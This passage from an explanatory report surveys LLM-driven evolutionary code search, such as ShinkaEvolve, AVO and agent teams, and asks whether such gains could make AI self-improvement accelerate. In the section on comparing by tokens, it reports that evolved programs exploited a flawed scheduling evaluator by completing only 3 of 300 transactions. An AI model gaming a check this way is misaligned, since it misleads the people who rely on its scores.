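| Machine learning competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Programming contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

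The simple methods were also quicker on the mathematical problems. They took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because many attempts could run in parallel.

Two of the three researchers had ties to Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve's lead author helped them run it, so they are less likely to have set it up badly. However, they ran it only once on each mathematical problem because of the cost, so luck may have decided some of the closer results.

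On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, none of the low-budget searches came close to AlphaEvolve, which had found 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. Both sampling methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so the gap doesn't show which search method is better.

Gideoni and colleagues also cite a later paper by Tsoukalas and colleagues, several of whom worked on AlphaEvolve. That paper reports that a very simple evolutionary pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open mathematical theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

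### What people put into the search

The prompt can matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes the best known result, advice on where to put larger and smaller circles, and the name of a suitable software library. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that gave little beyond the task.

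The mathematical formulation had an even larger effect. AlphaEvolve lowered a bound in Fourier analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search could consider a wider class of functions and optimize them more easily. ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods then all reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. This improvement came from the researchers' reformulation, and the choice of search method made little difference.

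The results also depend on the language model. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) measured how well different models did without evolution by taking the best of 12 direct attempts at each task. Models that did well on this test tended to finish with better programs after evolution, although the correlation wasn't perfect. DeepSeek-V3 had the best programs in the first generation but didn't make the largest gains later, so some models are better than others at improving existing code.

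### Equal tokens or equal numbers of programs

Researchers who compare systems on single runs can pick the wrong one. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM ran three evolutionary systems forty times each on five tasks. On a task about distributing data at low cost, EvoX had the lowest expected score for a single run but the highest score when the researchers kept the best of forty runs. A company that can run many searches may therefore prefer a different system from a company that can run only one.

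In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling on the same tasks and systems. They found that an evolved candidate takes 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because its prompt includes earlier programs, while an independent attempt takes 4,000 to 6,000. The same number of tokens therefore allows about six times as many independent attempts as evolved candidates.

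The table gives evolution's lead over independent sampling, as a range across the three systems:

| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Distributing data | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Serving language models | 0% | 0% |

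The Heilbronn triangle problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that evolution did well on this problem because editing a good program kept producing improvements for a long time. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good as an edit.

These figures probably understate evolution's lead. The comparison stopped when the researchers ran out of independent samples, at about a fifth of what the evolutionary searches used in total. At that point, evolution was still improving, while sampling had mostly levelled off.

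A flawed evaluator can also make evolution look far better than it is. On the scheduling task, one evolved program scored five times as high as the best independent attempt because it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Once Oved and colleagues required complete schedules from both methods, the lead fell to 2%. In the worst search, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit.

Comparing search methods by token count makes sense when testing a program costs almost nothing, but training methods are expensive to test. Suppose a million tokens cost $2 and each test takes nine GPU-hours at $5 an hour. One evolved candidate would cost about 5 cents in tokens and $45 in testing, while six independent attempts would cost about 6 cents in tokens and $270 in testing. A company should therefore compare these methods at equal numbers of programs, which favours evolution a little more. A kernel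 test that takes ten seconds would cost about 1.4 cents, so the tokens could well cost more than the test.

### What a search does with its attempts

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the searches as well as their final scores. They recorded 121 runs by four open-source systems, using five language models on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 iterations, and the runs produced more than 10,000 programs in total.

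The line of descent from the starting program to the best one was short, typically six programs deep on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Most attempts were on branches that didn't lead to the best program, which isn't necessarily a fault, since successful branches can't be identified in advance. But much of the work was repetitive. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same line of descent. This share grew during nearly every run.

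Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model sort the edits into nine types. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a human's about three quarters of the time. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were about 3.6 times as high for edits that added an outside software library, and 1.5 to 1.6 times as high for those that changed the program's structure or made it more efficient.

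They then tested whether an ordinary tuning method could replace part of the search. They took programs from the middle of the mathematical searches and tuned them with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to pick new settings to test, with a limit of 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the complete evolutionary run. A cheaper method could therefore often have replaced the later iterations, but it still needed the earlier ones to supply a program to tune.

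Google's Magellan already uses a conventional tuning program for such settings. The same approach might suit tiling heuristics, which probably also contain thresholds and other numbers to tune.

Luck also plays a part. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best program during a search and ran each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. The earlier programs in the prompt gave the model a good starting point, but getting the full improvement took a lucky reply.

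### AVO: an agent in place of the mutation step

In AlphaEvolve, the language model only writes the edits. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA instead gave the whole loop to a coding agent. They call their method an agentic variation operator. In evolutionary computation, a variation operator is the step that produces new candidates.

The agent can read all earlier versions and their scores, along with programming guides, chip documentation and the source code of existing kernels. It decides what to change, then edits, compiles, tests and profiles the code until it has a version worth keeping. A new version enters the archive only if it gives correct results and is at least as fast as the best one so far. A separate mechanism detects long periods without progress and suggests new directions.

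AVO's main runs have a single line of versions instead of a population, so they resemble Karpathy's Autoresearch more than AlphaEvolve. But the agent can return to any earlier version, and it can work through many failed attempts before it submits a change.

Chen and colleagues applied AVO to attention on the B200, a recent Nvidia data-center GPU. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, worked for seven days without human intervention, exploring over 500 ideas and saving 40 versions. The researchers compared the result with cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, and FlashAttention-4, an open-source kernel. Experts had spent months optimizing both for this generation of chips.

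The search targeted standard multi-head attention, which runs several attention calculations in parallel. The agent then took about 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, a common variant that saves memory by sharing some stored data between these calculations.

| Test | Lead over cuDNN | Lead over FlashAttention-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention, each word sees only earlier ones | 0.4% to 3.5% | 5.0% to 10.5% |
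| Grouped-query attention, best case | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| Multi-head attention, average over 80 settings | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Grouped-query attention, average over 80 settings | 7.1% | 2.5% |

When each word could see the whole text, the multi-head kernel was about 2% faster than cuDNN on longer texts and no faster, within measurement error, on shorter ones. The new multi-head kernel was faster than cuDNN in 68 of the 80 settings and faster than FlashAttention-4 in 74. The settings covered many text lengths and batch sizes that the search had never used, so the agent hadn't just tuned the kernel to a few test cases.

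These are small gains over excellent code, and they apply only to the forward pass. If the forward pass of attention took 5% of a training run, a 3.5% faster kernel would shorten the run by about 0.17%. The half-hour adaptation also relied on the week of work before it and on the experts' kernels that the agent could read.

Two of the agent's changes show why it helps to build on earlier versions of a kernel. In version 30, the agent let one group of threads start adjusting the first part of the output while the chip was still computing the second. The group then affected the kernel's speed more directly, and profiling showed that it was short of registers, the chip's fastest storage. In version 33, the agent gave it 88 registers instead of 80, which made one form of attention 2.1% faster. The extra registers would probably have helped less before version 30, when the group spent more time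 waiting. An independent attempt would have had to get both changes right at once.

### What the agent adds, and what a population adds

Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with three systems that run a more fixed search: K-Search, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. On three attention kernels for an H100, with about 11 hours for each, AVO's kernels were 22% to 39% faster than K-Search's, the best of the three. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent, but they matched running time rather than token use, so AVO may also have spent more on the language model.

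Removing parts of AVO showed that supervision mattered most. The table gives the running times of two kernels after 24 hours of search, in microseconds:

| Version of AVO | Grouped-query attention | Mixture-of-experts layer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.4 | 327 |
| Without the mechanism that detects stalls | 34.6 | 484 |
| Without the documentation and example code | 18.8 | 374 |

Without the stall detector, the agent often fixed one compilation error only to cause another, or alternated between a fast kernel that gave wrong results and a slow one that gave correct results.

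In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also gave AVO a population. Eight agents worked in parallel and shared their kernels every four hours. Their best kernels took 4% to 13% less time than the best from eight agents that worked separately for just as long. So a population still helped when agents wrote the code, but less than the stall detector did.

### Evolving Agent Teams: changing the searchers

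*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), by Cao, Mao and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, moves further from standard evolution. In its system, a supervising agent manages a team of coding agents and reorganizes the team whenever progress stops. The system has no population of programs and never combines two parents, so "evolving" in the name refers to changes in the team.

Their main example is a kernel for a type of attention that DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, uses when generating text. The fastest matrix instructions on an H100 are hard to use correctly. Single agents gave up on them after repeated errors, switched to slower instructions, and used the rest of their budget tuning a design that could never be fast. The supervisor responded by adding an agent to block any version without the fast instructions. Later it assigned one agent to a bug that was hard to fix while another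 kept improving the main kernel. When teams overlooked advice from earlier ones, it created a role for collecting their findings in one document.

With the same budget, the best single Claude Code agent reached 51% of the speed of FlashInfer's expert-written kernel, and the best team reached about 74%. With a larger budget, a team averaged 121% of FlashInfer's speed and beat it on 36 of 47 workloads. Cao and colleagues also compared their system with K-Search, which the same group had developed earlier. With the same language model and $800 per run, the teams reached 72% and 69% in two runs, while K-Search reached 60% in both.

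It is less clear how much the reorganizing itself contributes. Cao and colleagues compared their system with a fixed team of four agents, but they give the speed of the fixed team's kernel as 55% of FlashInfer's in one place and 31% in another. Reorganizing made the kernel about a third faster if 55% is right, and more than twice as fast if 31% is right. The fixed team also had only one run, while the evolving team's figure is the better of two runs.

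The averages can also hide slow cases. On a linear-attention kernel, the team's code averaged about four times FlashInfer's speed, but it was slower on 37 of 100 workloads. Most of the advantage came from small inputs, where FlashInfer spends much of its time on preparation.

### When a more elaborate agent doesn't help

More structure doesn't always make an agent better. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that had to follow the scientific method. At each step, it stated a hypothesis, predicted the result, wrote the code, ran a test and compared the outcome with its prediction. Its task was to find short DNA patterns that proteins bind to, and it wrote an algorithm that outperformed a standard tool and ran 11 times as fast.

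Smith then tested ten variants of the loop against independent attempts by the same model, and seven did no better. The complete version did worse than independent attempts while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best variant gave the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. Smith concludes that the agent mostly drew on what the model had learned in training, and that the gains came from sampling and selection.

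Smith worked alone and studied only one problem, but fixed the plan of the comparison in advance, which makes the result harder to dismiss. It may differ from AVO's results because the tasks differ. A language model can write a decent pattern-finding program from well-known methods in one reply, but writing a competitive kernel for a new GPU takes compiling, debugging and profiling. An agent that can do these things therefore has more to gain from continuing to work on the same code.

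### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives its models the code that trains a small language model and measures how much faster they can make the code run. Its models reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

These figures look less dramatic when expressed as time saved, which rose from 67% to 98%. If the amount of arithmetic stayed the same, the original program must have run at less than 2% of the speed its hardware could reach. An agent can only achieve such a result when the starting code is very slow.

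Google's 1% saving on Gemini can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 52-fold gain, because it came from one well-tuned kernel that took up only about 5% of the training run. Anthropic's models could work on the whole training program, and the program was for a small model, so their gain is weak evidence of what they could do for a frontier training run.

Anthropic's task is more useful for comparing Anthropic's own models over time. If the starting code, the time limit and the agents' tools stayed the same, the rise from 3 to 52 came from better language models. Switching to a newer model might therefore improve a search like AlphaEvolve's more than redesigning its loop would.

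## What gains of this size mean for the pace of AI progress

Cutting training time by 1% is equivalent to two or three days of progress, at the usual estimates of how fast training methods improve. Gains this small could still matter if each one helped AI systems find the next. In the most detailed calculation so far, from September 2026, this feedback is too weak to keep AI progress accelerating on its own, but the calculation relies on numbers that nobody has measured well.

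### One percent in proportion

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same level of performance. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues put the improvement at about threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrived at a similar figure from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and others, gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from no progress to 50-fold.

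If efficiency grows by a factor F each year, a 1% cut in training time is worth

365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln(F) days of progress,

where ln is the natural logarithm. That gives 3.3 days for F = 3 and 2 days for F = 6.

Some estimates are higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looks at how quickly later developers match a level that an earlier model reached. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a much slower rate for hardware, with the computing power a dollar buys growing about 1.3-fold a year.

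| Measure of progress | Yearly factor | Worth of a 1% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3 | 14 days |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2024 estimate | 3 | 3.3 days |
| Algorithmic efficiency, *Rosetta Stone* | 6 | 2.0 days |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Ho's guess | 10 | 1.6 days |
| Catch-up progress, MIRI | 60 | 0.9 days |

Most of these rows compare the Gemini kernel's gain in hardware efficiency with gains in algorithmic efficiency. The comparison is still useful because both make a training budget go further. The hardware row is a closer comparison, and there the saving equals two weeks of progress. Even that match is imperfect, because the kernel made better use of the chips Google had rather than making chips cheaper.

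It would take about 69 independent savings of 1% to double what a budget buys, since 0.99 to the power of 69 is about 0.5. Kernels may not have room for much more than one doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel at 50% efficiency, which can improve by at most a factor of two. Algorithmic progress at threefold a year achieves the same doubling in about seven and a half months, and it can then continue.

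A single saving makes every later model arrive a few days earlier, but it doesn't speed up progress after that. A company would need a steady supply of such savings to change the pace. One independent 1% saving every month would raise a yearly efficiency gain from 3 times to about 3.4 times, which would be noticeable but not dramatic.

The money involved can make the gain look more important than it is. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, saving 1% for a year would be worth almost $400 million. But Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, so it rises by 1% in less than three days.

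The 1% saving may also apply to only part of Google's research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If Google's split is similar and only final runs use the new heuristic, the saving is 0.1% of research computing. But experiments on similar models probably use the same kernel, which would make the saving larger.

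### What the yearly estimates include

Ho doubts that new algorithms are the main explanation for a threefold or tenfold yearly improvement in efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at tenfold a year its methods should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look that different. He thinks better training data accounts for much of the gap, since developers now filter their data heavily and add text generated by other models.

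Another part may come from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same result in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Because the advantage grows with the size of the run, a company that trains larger transformers each year appears to become more efficient without inventing anything. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as mistaking one old improvement for a series of new ones.

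The experiments used small models, and Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results across five orders of magnitude. He also notes that AI systems improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger scale.

If either explanation is right, new code-level ideas contribute less to yearly progress than the headline rates suggest. A 1% gain then looks somewhat larger compared with that year's other new ideas. But a search over kernels or optimizers would also be targeting a fairly small part of what has driven progress.

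### A simple model of feedback

The argument that small gains could matter rests on feedback. Suppose a first gain *g* makes possible a further gain *r* times as large, which makes possible another one *r* times as large again. For *r* below 1, the total is

g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r).

If the first round's gain, g, is 1% and each later gain is r = 0.5 times the one before, the gains are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 2%. With r = 0.9, the total is 10%. If r is 1, every round adds 1% and the total grows without limit. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

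Growth without limit can still be slow. With r = 1.1 and a round every six months, it would take 22 gains, or more than ten years, to double what a budget buys. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds the same kind of limit on speed in a more elaborate model. The feedback can't speed up beyond a certain rate unless the time between successive AI models gets shorter, however much a company spends on research.

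Burtsev's counterpart to *r* is

χ × a / σ,

where *a* is how much a better AI system could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of this benefit that survives review, testing and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. More money or more researchers speed up progress but leave this ratio unchanged in the basic version of his model. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence of strong feedback, and a company could pass the threshold without anyone noticing at first.

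The ratio can also be higher for an industry than for any company in it. Suppose two companies each turn a 1% gain into a further 0.6% for themselves and 0.5% for the other. Alone, each company would turn an initial 1% gain into 2.5% in total. If both companies start with a 1% gain, each gains 1.1% in the next round, and the gains keep growing. Google has shared only part of what it learned. It published AlphaEvolve's general method, which other developers then copied, but not the Gemini heuristic.

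*r* can also change from round to round. If it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.2 with each round, a first gain of 1% grows to a total of about 5.2%, and then progress stops. For the first round or two, this would look just like the start of a runaway process.

### What could strengthen or weaken the feedback

Better language models are the most obvious way to raise *r*, since they write better edits. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next generation of Gemini on what AlphaEvolve discovers, so that the model can produce similar solutions without a long search. This would probably help the next AlphaEvolve more than slightly cheaper training would.

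More evaluators would help too, because each one opens another part of the training software to automatic search. Novikov and colleagues expect early successes to persuade more people to write evaluators. Engineers who no longer spend weeks tuning block sizes could write some of them, although Google hasn't said how these engineers use the time.

In a single kernel, *r* is always below 1, because each speedup leaves less time for the next one to save. If engineers repeatedly sped up the Gemini kernel by 23%, *r* would be 0.81. To keep *r* from falling, they have to keep finding other code that takes up a lot of time and nobody has tuned well.

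Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a similar reason. AI helps most where results are easy to check, as with kernels, and less with new model designs. Once AI has made the easily checked parts of training cheap, the other parts make up most of the cost, and progress depends on them.

Experiments are another constraint. Searching for better learning methods requires training models, and the discoveries may not work at full scale, so thousands of additional ideas are of little use without the chips to test them. There may also be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once, even if they are AI systems. In one of the reports in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

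### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, have made the most explicit attempt to put numbers on the feedback. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. In their model, this happens if

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources companies put into research have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training computation by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points. The condition is therefore met if each additional point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

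The estimate for the current effect is cruder. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching it would have required about a twelvefold gain.

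In the simple model, these figures imply an *r* of about 0.56, so a lasting 1% saving would eventually grow to about 2.3%. The saving's direct effect is small. By the same figures, training with 1% more computation would add less than 0.07 points to a model's score, while the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two recent OpenAI models, is 4 points.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs, however. Cunningham and colleagues use the 2024 estimate of threefold algorithmic progress. The table repeats their calculation with the higher estimates and with a smaller rise in productivity, and gives the resulting *r*:

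| Rise in research productivity | 3x progress a year | 6x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 |

With a fourfold rise in productivity and Ho's guess of tenfold progress, the feedback would already be strong enough to sustain itself, but there are good reasons to doubt this combination. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain. Human work is also only one input to research, so doubling staff productivity doesn't double the output of a laboratory that is short of chips. If much of the measured algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs, the return to research is also lower.

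On the other hand, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each additional point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The feedback is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but 9% is uncomfortably close to 15%. In METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe their calculation as a loose first draft and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

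### What AlphaEvolve shows about self-improvement

In 2025, Novikov and colleagues at Google found it intriguing that AlphaEvolve could make its own future base models more efficient, but they called the gains "moderate" and said that feedback to the next version took months.

Others have put more weight on the loop's existence. In Google DeepMind (2026), Jeff Dean describes AlphaEvolve's work on chip design as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, considers the evidence for AI self-improvement real, including agents that optimize chips with little supervision, but considers the bottlenecks real too.

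Sceptics see AlphaEvolve's gains as ordinary kernel tuning. Language models were already good at speeding up kernels before AlphaEvolve, and automatic tuners were choosing block sizes long before that. Faster matrix multiplication also doesn't make Gemini better at research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that improving one component of an AI system doesn't necessarily improve its ability to do research. Improvement is recursive only if the gains from one cycle increase the capacity for further gains.

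Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. According to Whitfill and Cunningham, some people use the term whenever AI contributes to better AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. AlphaEvolve clearly meets the loosest definition but not the strictest, since people chose the kernel, collected the input shapes and wrote the evaluator. Nothing Google has published suggests that its gains are large enough to make growth faster than exponential.

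The sceptics are right that the effect is small, but their objection that the task is ordinary is weaker. An ordinary improvement can help further research as much as a brilliant one if it saves enough computation or time. AlphaEvolve shows that a company can use one model's edits to make the next model cheaper to train. We can infer very little about *r* from this, because the size of one gain doesn't determine the size of the next. Google would have to show that a Gemini model trained with AlphaEvolve's help was better at finding further improvements because of that help, rather than because of the many other changes between versions.

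### Signs that AI is speeding up research

Evidence from coding agents is more recent than the evidence from AlphaEvolve and suggests a larger effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. *When AI builds itself* also compares Claude with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

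OpenAI similarly reports that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's AI spending rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged code requiring very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

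None of these figures measures how much sooner a better model arrives. Spending and computing are inputs, and researchers may spend more on AI because it has become more useful for routine work. Lines of code are closer to an output, but eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, especially if experiments have to wait for chips. The Codex result is more informative because it comes from an attempt to account for effort, although it covers one software project, not model training.

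Forecasters also disagree. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training computation with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about what AI will be able to do without people, and the METR forecasts are about speed, so both could be right. An AI system might be able to run the whole research process and still spend most of its time waiting for training runs to finish.
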